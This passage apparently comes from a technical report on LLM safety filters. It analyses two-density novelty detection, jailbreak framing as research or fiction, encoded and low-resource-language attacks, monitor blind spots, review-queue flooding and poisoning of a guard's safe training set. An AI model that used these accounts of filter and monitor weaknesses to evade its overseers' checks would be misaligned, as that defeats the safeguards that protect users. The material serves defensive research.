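Some unusual formats resemble known unsafe text instead of fitting neither class. The Gemini tests also included a safety classifier that judged whether emails contained hidden instructions. It wrongly flagged 82% of harmless spam emails in tests with one Gemini model and 31% with another. According to the Gemini team, this is probably because spam overlaps with the content the classifier had learned to treat as a violation. A two-density rule might label such emails "unsafe only", so they wouldn't reach the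 developer's process for unfamiliar text.

### Harmless specialist topics

A question about beekeeping or patent law may fit neither class because few training examples cover that subject. The guard may still judge it correctly. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. It was equally accurate on reviews of businesses, at about 95%, but perplexity still detected the change of subject with an AUROC of 0.78.

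How easily a density model detects a change in text is a poor guide to whether the classifier will make mistakes. A classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another fell from 90% accuracy to 68% on text from a different source, and perplexity detected the change in source with an AUROC of 0.95. For the shift from short film reviews to business reviews, the AUROC was even higher, at 0.99, but accuracy rose slightly.

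Arora and colleagues suggest that when only the background changes, adapting the classifier to the new subject may be better than detecting the unfamiliar text. For a safety filter, that could mean adding harmless examples from specialist fields. But the filter would also need harmful examples from those fields, or the added safe text might lead it to mistake harmful chemistry for ordinary chemistry.

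### New categories of harm

New harms are the main reason to use the two-density rule, but they can fall under any of its four outcomes. A new kind of threat may share enough wording with old threats to fit the unsafe class, in which case an ordinary guard would probably catch it too. A harmful request in an odd style may fit neither class. A harmful request that reads like a normal question may fit only the safe class, and the rule then passes it.

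Novelty detection produced large gains on jailbreaks but almost none on insecure code, two of the seven unfamiliar failures that Feng and colleagues tested. The same weakness seems to appear in Arora and colleagues' tests, where perplexity had an AUROC of 0.75 on new categories of encyclopedia entry, compared with 0.89 for the classifier's confidence.

Detection was close to chance when people changed film reviews as little as possible to reverse their meaning. The AUROC was 0.54 for perplexity and 0.64 for the classifier's confidence. Many harmful requests differ from harmless ones by a similarly small edit, as XSTest's pairs show. Such an edit can change the correct label while leaving the density almost the same.

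The classifier's advantage on new categories may not carry over to a guard. A news classifier with five labels can split its probability among several of them when it is given text on a new topic. A guard has only two labels, and if a new kind of harm has none of the features that the guard links to "unsafe", it can label the text safe with high confidence.

### Harmful requests in ordinary wording

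Plainly worded harmful text is easy to classify when the harm is well known and the embedding reflects it. For example, the rule should label a direct request for bomb instructions "unsafe only".

With perplexity as the density, the same request may look normal under both models. Most of its words and grammar are also common in safe text, so the few words that reveal the harm have little effect on the average. Perplexity filters have failed on readable attacks for this reason. Adding a second perplexity model trained on unsafe text wouldn't fix this, since a fluent request would probably have low perplexity under that model too. Comparing the two models, as the ratio does, might still separate the classes.

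The rule is weakest when the harm is new but the wording is ordinary, because a high density under the safe model is enough to prevent a flag. A developer could raise the safe limit so that more texts count as unlike safe text, but the filter would then also flag harmless requests with similar wording.

### When the response reveals the meaning

Some prompts are ambiguous until the model answers them. *PROOD* (Tint, 2025) gives the example "How can I kill a child", which might be a violent request or a programmer's question about stopping a "child process". An answer about operating systems shows that the model treated it as a programming question.

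PROOD joins the embeddings of the prompt and response and fits two Gaussians to the joined embeddings, one for an unwanted category and one for everything else. Tint calls the unwanted category "out-of-distribution", but PROOD is fitted to examples of it, so its Gaussian is an unsafe density here. A language model writes the examples, 200 for each class in most tests.

These are far too few examples to estimate a full covariance matrix, so PROOD keeps only the variance of each number and the covariance between matching numbers in the prompt and response embeddings. With 768 numbers in each embedding, this leaves 2,304 distinct entries instead of 1,180,416. In Tint's tests, the version with a full matrix had an F1 of zero.

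On OR-Bench, whose harmless prompts touch on sensitive subjects, PROOD's F1 averaged 0.93 over ten categories of harm, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.89 for COOD, an earlier detector that used only the prompts. On AdvBench, PROOD scored 0.93 and COOD 0.87. With COOD's scoring formula in place of the Gaussians, PROOD still scored 0.92 there, so most of the gain seems to come from using the response.

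Some of the published comparisons can't be right, however. COOD's reported FPR at 95% recall on AdvBench is 7.8%, which would require an AUROC of at least 0.88, but its reported AUROC is 0.82. It is also unclear how much PROOD relies on refusals. Llama 3, which wrote the responses, has its own safety training, and refusals such as "I can't help with that" are easy to recognise. If PROOD relies heavily on them, it will be less useful on harmful requests that the model answers, which are the most important ones to catch.

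PROOD compares its two densities by their ratio, so it can't flag text that fits neither class. It reads up to 20 tokens of the response, stopping early if the ratio clearly favors one class. If the ratio still favors neither clearly after 20 tokens, PROOD lets the response continue. A rule that checks each density separately could use the same Gaussians to flag a prompt-response pair that fits neither class, though Tint didn't test this.

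The response doesn't help the filter when the harm depends on who is asking. A locked-out tenant and a burglar would receive the same instructions for opening a lock, and both the question and the answer could fit both classes. The filter would need other information, such as earlier messages. Scoring each message separately can also miss a harmful aim pursued through a series of messages that each look harmless.

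### Research, fiction and the boundary between the classes

Framing a harmful request as research or fiction adds harmless content, which can move the request's embedding away from those of other unsafe texts. Ahmed and colleagues tested Reflex-Guard on 60 such requests, and it flagged none at its default threshold of 0.25. They conclude that the framing moves the prompts into a region between the harmful and harmless clusters.

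How the two-density rule would classify such a prompt depends on how far apart the clusters are. In the earlier examples with one-number embeddings and a spread of 1, a prompt at the midpoint fits both classes when their centres are 4 units apart and neither when they are 10 apart. If the framing moves the prompt most of the way to the safe centre, the prompt fits only the safe class. Reflex-Guard's scores can't distinguish these cases.

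The reported scores are also inconsistent. Ahmed and colleagues say that most of the framed prompts scored between 0.019 and 0.023, but also that the average was 0.05 and that a threshold of 0.03 catches all 60. The results at other thresholds fit the average of 0.05. They also report that no harmless prompt scored above 0.027, so a threshold of 0.03 would cause no false alarms. But the guard's published precision at 0.25 implies that about one harmless prompt in 20 scored above even that threshold. The guard clearly catches none of the framed prompts at 0.25, but the claim that a lower threshold would catch them all without false alarms is doubtful.

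Harmless requests near the boundary are also a problem. For example, a novelist may ask for a story about a crime, or a nurse may ask about dangerous waste. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci et al., 2026) shows how much a detector's results can depend on whether its test includes such prompts.

Their method measures entropy, which is a model's uncertainty about the next token. If the model gives token $v$ the probability $p_t(v)$ at position $t$, the entropy is

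$$H_t=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Researchers estimated entropy at several layers inside a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, and recorded how it changed as each model processed a prompt. For the Llama and Qwen models, the best score was the share of steps at which entropy fell. About two-thirds of the way through the layers, this score separated harmful prompts from everyday requests with an average AUROC of 0.94 for each model. For the Gemma model, they counted rises instead, and the AUROC was 0.76.

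Nikolenko and colleagues then replaced the everyday requests with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, a benchmark that deliberately includes safe requests on sensitive subjects. Examples include requests for a fictional biography of an identity thief and for instructions on disposing of hazardous medical waste. The average AUROC fell to 0.35 for Llama and Qwen and 0.44 for Gemma, all below chance.

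They attribute the fall in AUROC to overlap between the harmless and harmful prompts. But overlap alone would lower it only to about 0.5. The Llama AUROC against one harmful collection was 0.09, so something was separating the groups in the wrong direction.

Differences in prompt length may explain why the highest entropy anywhere in a prompt, measured at Llama's first layer, separated the original groups with an AUROC of 0.93. The model has done little processing by that layer, but a longer prompt has more chances to reach a high maximum. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with length for future work. Until someone makes that comparison, the study is better evidence that easy harmless test sets inflate a detector's results than that harmless boundary prompts are internally similar to harmful ones.

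A two-density filter needs to be tested on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If its safe examples are all everyday requests, a crime writer's question may fit only the unsafe class. Adding such questions to the safe examples makes the two densities overlap more, so more prompts fit both classes and need another method to classify them.

### Expected results by kind of text

In the table, "high" means the text should fit the class and "low" means it shouldn't. The placements are predictions for the two-density rule, because most of the evidence comes from perplexity filters, classifiers and single novelty detectors.

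| Kind of text | Safe density | Unsafe density | Evidence | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded text | Usually low, but some embeddings place it near safe text | Low, unless the unsafe examples include it | Zychlinski and Kainan; Ahmed and colleagues | Strong for characters per token in English; weak for densities |
| Harmful request with a machine-optimised string | Low | Low with perplexity, high with some embeddings | Alon and Kamfonas; Jain and colleagues; Ahmed and colleagues | Strong for perplexity; limited for embeddings (60 prompts) |
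| Language missing from both training sets | Low, unless the representation covers the language | Low, with the same exception | The Swahili test | Moderate: one language, with large differences between detectors |
| Unusual format | Low | Usually low, but high for formats that resemble known harms | Alon and Kamfonas; Feng and colleagues' tool tests | Moderate for false alarms; weak for finding harm |
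| Harmless specialist topic | Often low | Low | Arora and colleagues | Moderate: several datasets, none about safety |
| New category of harm | High or low, depending on wording | Often low | Feng and colleagues' seven failures; Arora and colleagues | Moderate: results vary widely by category |
| Known harm in ordinary wording | High with perplexity, low with a good embedding | High | The Gemini tests; Pratap and colleagues | Strong that perplexity filters miss it |
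| Harm that depends on context | High | High or low | Tint | Weak: covers only cases where the response helps |
| Harmful request framed as research or fiction | Uncertain | Uncertain | Ahmed and colleagues | Weak: 60 prompts and inconsistent scores |
| Harmless request near the boundary | High or low, depending on the safe examples | Often high | Nikolenko and colleagues | Weak: no density test, and length may explain the result |

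## False alarms and what to do with flagged texts

Most text that resembles neither training set is harmless, because people send an AI system odd recipes, homework and spreadsheets far more often than new kinds of attack. The usefulness of a flag therefore depends on how rare new harms are and on what the filter does with flagged text.

Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day. Of these, 1,000 are harmful in a way that is new to the filter, and the rest are harmless. A filter with 60% recall and a 1% FPR flags 600 of the harmful prompts and 9,990 of the harmless ones, so only about 6% of its flags are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of prompts is harmful, and the filter has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share of correct flags is

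$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

Better recall hardly changes this. Even if the filter caught all 1,000 harmful prompts, only 9% of its flags would be correct. With recall unchanged, cutting the FPR to 0.1% would make 38% of flags correct, and cutting it to 0.06% would make half of them correct. An FPR limit of 0.06% needs at least 1,666 safe calibration texts, and in practice it would also reduce recall.

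Blocking every flagged prompt means refusing about 17 harmless prompts for each harmful one stopped. That may be worthwhile to prevent help with a biological weapon, but not to prevent a rude joke.

### False positive rates on new users and topics

The 1% in this example is hard to guarantee, because the two-density rule's bound on flagged safe inputs holds only if new safe texts come from the same source as the calibration texts.

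Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured false alarms when the prompts used to set thresholds differ from those users send. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to harmless prompts from real chatbot users. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful examples, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the real prompts, depending on the language model. A perplexity filter flagged 12% to 17%. The calibration set had only 200 prompts, but its size doesn't explain the gap for MTK, because calibrating MTK on equally small sets of real prompts gave lower rates.

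Recalibrating on real prompts brought MTK's FPR back to about 5%, but on Llama 2 its average recall over twelve kinds of jailbreak fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. At a 1% FPR target, none of the four activation-based detectors averaged more than 41.6% recall on any model, so the 60% recall in the example is optimistic.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a similar failure for a filter based on text similarity. At its thresholds, the filter flagged none of 192 harmless calibration replies from either of two AI models, but it flagged 8% of one model's harmless replies and 36% of the other's when the request templates and source formats were new.

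A low overall FPR can also hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose a filter flags half of the harmless messages from a group that sends 1% of the traffic, and 0.5% of everyone else's. Its overall FPR is about 1%, but that group gets about half of the false alarms. Feng and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector, which flagged nearly all harmless Swahili, would look accurate on a service with few Swahili speakers.

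Text written in a dialect is also at risk of false alarms. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which detectors of harmful content disproportionately flagged African American English, even when the text did not mention race. It also cites evidence that data filters remove a disproportionate amount of this dialect from language models' training data. A model trained on what remains would probably assign lower probability to the dialect, so a perplexity filter would flag it more often. If its speakers then give up on the service, the next set of safe examples drawn from the logs may contain even less of their writing.

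*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that invalid thresholds can concentrate the burden in this way, and recommends reporting results by group. A developer can go further and keep a separate safe calibration list for each group $g$. The filter then uses the largest of the resulting p-values:

$$p_{\text{safe}}(x)=\max_g\,p_g(x)$$

The method flags a safe text from a listed group only if the text is improbable even for that group, so each group's average false positive rate stays within the limit. A 1% limit requires at least 99 calibration texts per group. The method protects only the groups that the developer listed.

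The filter may also lose most of its recall, since the group with the most unusual harmless text effectively sets the threshold. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for malicious instructions, reports an extreme case. One detector scored ordinary documents so high that limiting its false positive rate on them to 1% made it miss 98% to 99% of the attacks hidden in documents.

### Setting the threshold on prompts that sound alarming

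The choice of harmless prompts can change which filter looks better. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (October 2026), Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar tested latent harm monitors, which use a language model's activations to judge whether a prompt is harmful. They used 1,712 harmful prompts and 536 harmless ones. Of the harmless prompts, 300 imitated the style of a jailbreak, and 236 were ordinary instructions with a word or two changed to sound violent or criminal, such as a request for synonyms that the user can "murder" in an essay.

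They compared each monitor with the model's own refusals. For each of 15 models, they set the monitor's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused, then counted how many harmful prompts the monitor and the model each caught. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones.

The table shows, in percentage points, how many more harmful prompts each filter caught than the model refused. The linear probe is a simple classifier that reads activations at the end of the user's request. The embedding classifier was trained on the same examples but reads an ordinary text embedding.

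| Harmless prompts used to set the threshold | Linear probe | Embedding classifier | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 536 | −2.0 | +1.2 | +6.8 |
| Jailbreak-style only | −7.9 | +0.8 | +6.4 |
| Alarming-sounding only | +47.1 | +3.4 | +3.1 |

When the threshold is set on alarming-sounding prompts, the probe flags 59% of the harmless jailbreak-style prompts, even though it looks far better than any other method at that threshold. The model refuses only 4% of these harmless prompts. One of them was a question about Stephen Hawking's contributions to science, presented as part of a fictitious system upgrade.

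The probe's training data probably explains this. The harmless examples included many alarming-sounding requests, so the probe learned to give such requests low scores. A threshold that only has to stay above those scores can be very low, so many other harmless prompts exceed it. A density model of safe text could have the same problem if its developer fitted and calibrated it mostly on crime writers' questions.

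Mishra and colleagues advise calibrating on difficult harmless prompts, but their results show that one kind of difficult prompt isn't enough. The size of the 47-point gain is uncertain because even the threshold for the full set of harmless prompts depended on only about 24 flagged prompts per model, and nobody checked the alarming prompts by hand. Still, the probe beat the model's refusals in 14 of the 15 models when the threshold was set on the alarming prompts, and in only one when it was set on all the harmless prompts.

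### Responses to a flag

The table applies five possible responses to the flagged prompts in the example.

| Response | Effect on the 9,990 harmless prompts | Effect on the 600 harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Refused | Stopped |
| Hold for a person | Delayed, perhaps for hours | Mostly stopped, if staff keep up |
| Send to a slower model | Briefly delayed, and a few refused | Stopped if the slower model recognises the harm |
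| Answer with restrictions | Answered less fully | Made less useful, but not stopped |
| Log for retraining | None | Answered now, perhaps caught in future |

**Human review** of 10,590 flags a day, at two minutes each, takes 353 hours, or about 44 people working eight hours without a break. If staff can read only 1,000 flags, chosen at random, they will see about 57 of the 600 harmful prompts. Reading the strangest texts first helps only if harmful texts tend to be stranger than harmless ones, and some harmless texts, such as a corrupted spreadsheet, may be stranger than any attack.

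*Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) describes how a full alert queue can cause missed attacks in intrusion detection, which looks for attackers in computer logs. In one replay with a cap of ten alerts, the system dropped both alerts about a real attack because earlier alerts had already reached the cap. Four of its five detectors had agreed on the dropped alerts, and raising the cap recovered them. On other data, a cap of ten kept both attack campaigns, but a cap of five lost both. An attacker who knew about the cap could also fill the queue first by sending strange but harmless text.

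**A slower model** can review flagged texts for much less money than a person. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system that runs a compute-intensive classifier only on content that a lighter one has flagged. In the example, the slower model would run on about 1% of prompts, so even if it used 100 times as much compute per prompt as the first filter, it would only roughly double the total compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites research in which such a pair achieved most of the larger model's performance with little more compute than the lighter detector uses alone.

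A second check can also make the remaining flags far more reliable. If the slower model confirms 90% of the harmful prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, 540 harmful and about 500 harmless prompts remain, and 52% of flags are right. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general formula. Let $\Omega$ be the odds that a prompt is harmful before any check, and let $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ be each check's recall divided by its FPR. The share of correct flags after both checks is

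$$\frac{\Omega\Lambda_1\Lambda_2}{1+\Omega\Lambda_1\Lambda_2}$$

Here $\Omega$ is 1/999, $\Lambda_1$ is 60 and $\Lambda_2$ is 18. The formula assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. If the second always repeats the first one's mistakes, $\Lambda_2$ is effectively 1 and the second check adds nothing. This is a risk with new harms, because a larger guard trained on the same examples may have the same gaps. It can also happen when a monitor reads the activations of the model it checks. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, the monitors that consistently caught more harmful requests than the model refused were closely tied to the model's decision to refuse, so they tended to miss the harmful requests it was most willing to answer.

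Novelty may be a better reason than the first filter's uncertainty to send a text to the slower model. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a pair of classifiers in which the first sent the second only the texts it classified with low confidence. With a narrow definition of low confidence, it sent just 6% of a set of disguised texts, because it misclassified many of the others with high confidence. Widening the definition raised this to 55% and improved F1 by 33 points, but required many more second checks.

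**A restricted answer** suits cases where refusal would be excessive. An AI system could reply without being able to send email or run code, or it could explain how locks work without giving steps for opening one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* recommends limiting a system's access to such tools when the evidence doesn't support an alarm threshold. Limiting access helps less when the information itself is dangerous.

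**Logging** costs users nothing and protects nobody that day, so its value depends on what the developer learns from the log.

### The case for two densities

A second density lets the filter block known harms immediately and keep unfamiliar text for review. Suppose the service also receives 10,000 requests a day for known harms. A detector that models only safe text might flag 9,500 of them and put them in the same list as the 10,590 unfamiliar prompts, for a total of about 20,000. The two-density rule labels most of the known harms "unsafe only". With a 1% unsafe limit, no more than about 100 of them would reach the reviewers on an average day.

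The objection is that this removes the easy cases and leaves the false alarms. About half of the single list is harmful, compared with 7% of the shorter queue, and reviewers still face 9,990 harmless texts a day. An ordinary guard could do much of the same sorting. Either way, the developer still needs a way to handle the unfamiliar texts that takes little reviewer time, such as using a slower model or reviewing similar texts together.

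### AdaptiveGuard: learning from each flag

AdaptiveGuard, presented at the software engineering conference ASE in 2025, uses flagged prompts to update the guard, and each flag triggers an update. Yang and colleagues developed it with Transurban, a toll-road company that runs an AI assistant for its customers. The guard's OOD score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearer of the safe and unsafe centres. It flagged 95.5% of disguised harmful prompts and about 3.5% of ordinary ones.

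To test the updates, Yang and colleagues used 992 disguised prompts that the detector had flagged, covering ten jailbreak techniques. For each technique, they set aside 50 prompts for testing and updated the guard on the rest, one prompt at a time. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, though the slowest technique took 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, needed a median of four.

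The updates barely changed the guard's performance on old data. Its F1 on 954 ordinary prompts moved by at most 0.4 points and ended at about 85%, compared with 80% when all the weights were retrained. In another test, a single guard learned all ten techniques in sequence and caught every test prompt for each one. But Yang and colleagues tested each technique just after the guard had learned it, so this doesn't show whether the guard still recognised the first technique after learning the tenth.

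A bigger problem is that every prompt used for the updates was an attack. In the million-prompt example, 94% of flags are harmless, and a guard that learned to treat all of them as unsafe would soon block ordinary users. One of the ten techniques was translation into Zulu. A guard that learned to block all Zulu would have blocked every one of those test prompts, and the mistake would have gone unnoticed because the 954 ordinary prompts included no Zulu. A person or another model has to label the flagged prompts before the guard learns from them.

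### Sangfor's guardrail: reviewing groups before learning

Sangfor's production system has people make that decision. It sets aside conversations that are farther from their nearest training examples than 99% of the training examples are from theirs, and passes them to staff in groups of at least 30. Ming and colleagues recalculate the threshold after each update, so the kinds of text the guard has learned no longer count as new.

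Staff decide whether each group is a new harm, a harmless change in how people use the product, or noise. This saves a lot of work because one decision covers many conversations, but a single dangerous request never reaches staff this way. Staff also gather new jailbreaks from customers, internal tests, research papers and security forums. Ming and colleagues say that most new categories of harm are discovered through customers, such as a bank that noticed requests for gambling advice. The system's results are therefore better evidence about its training process than about its novelty score.

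Once staff confirm a threat, the rest is mostly automatic:

1. Language models write about 4,000 new examples, half harmful and half harmless. For a new category of harm, the harmless ones cover the same topic, such as advice against gambling.
2. Another model checks the labels against rules written for that threat.
3. The system keeps all the examples that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, and a sample of the easier ones.
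4. It trains a new guard from the original base model on these and all the examples kept from earlier rounds.
5. It releases the new guard if F1 on the new threat is at least 95 and F1 on no earlier threat has fallen by more than 5 points. Otherwise it runs a further round of training or writes new examples.

A round takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The other, an attack in a language with little training data, went to staff after two failed attempts.

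Training the guard on both harmful and harmless examples reduced both false alarms and misses. The original guard flagged 67% of harmless role-play prompts. After training on such prompts, it flagged 1.7%, and recall stayed at about 97%. On gambling, recall rose from 43% to 99% while the false positive rate fell from 18% to 1.5%. After six rounds, F1 had risen on five of six general safety tests and fallen by 0.2 points on the sixth.

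Ming and colleagues also ran AdaptiveGuard on six of the threats. Its detector flagged no examples of two of them, false claims about territory and misinformation that could cause physical harm, because the text looked ordinary. Without a flag, the guard never updated, and its F1 on the territorial claims was 19%, compared with 99% for Sangfor's final version. On the other four threats, the detector flagged 20% to 60% of the examples. A competitor ran this test, but the results are consistent with the earlier evidence that distance from both classes is a poor guide to new harms in ordinary wording.

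### Harmful text in the safe set

Reviewers who label unfamiliar text will sometimes add harmful examples to the safe set. If they are right 95% of the time, they will mark 30 of the 600 harmful prompts as safe each day. These mistakes may do little damage if they are spread over many topics, but if most of them concern one ambiguous kind of request, the filter may stop flagging it. In the Swahili test, adding only 20 examples to the safe data made most Swahili look familiar to the filter.

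Nearest-neighbour scores can be just as easy to distort. If reviewers mistakenly add ten near-copies of a harmful request to the safe training set, a score that averages the distances to the ten nearest examples becomes low for similar requests. The unsafe density model can't correct this error if the harm is new, so those requests fit only the safe class and pass. Reviewers then see no more examples, so they have little chance of discovering their mistake. Mistakenly adding harmless text to the unsafe set is easier to notice because blocked users can complain.

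Harmful texts mislabelled as safe in the calibration list can cause the filter to miss unfamiliar text. With 199 safe calibration texts and a 1% limit, the filter treats a new text as unlike safe text only if at most one calibration text scores as low or lower. If the list contains two very strange harmful texts, any new text that scores higher than both passes the safe test, so the filter misses all but the most extreme unfamiliar text. Larger lists have the same weakness whenever the share of such mislabelled texts reaches the limit.

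An attacker could try to cause these errors, for example by sending many borderline requests and hoping reviewers approve them. Ming and colleagues keep human confirmation partly because it makes the system harder to poison. Their label check also screens the harmless examples for disguised harm, such as a betting guide written as neutral analysis. Because each round starts again from the base model, they can keep a bad update out of the next guard if they also remove the bad examples from the accumulated data.
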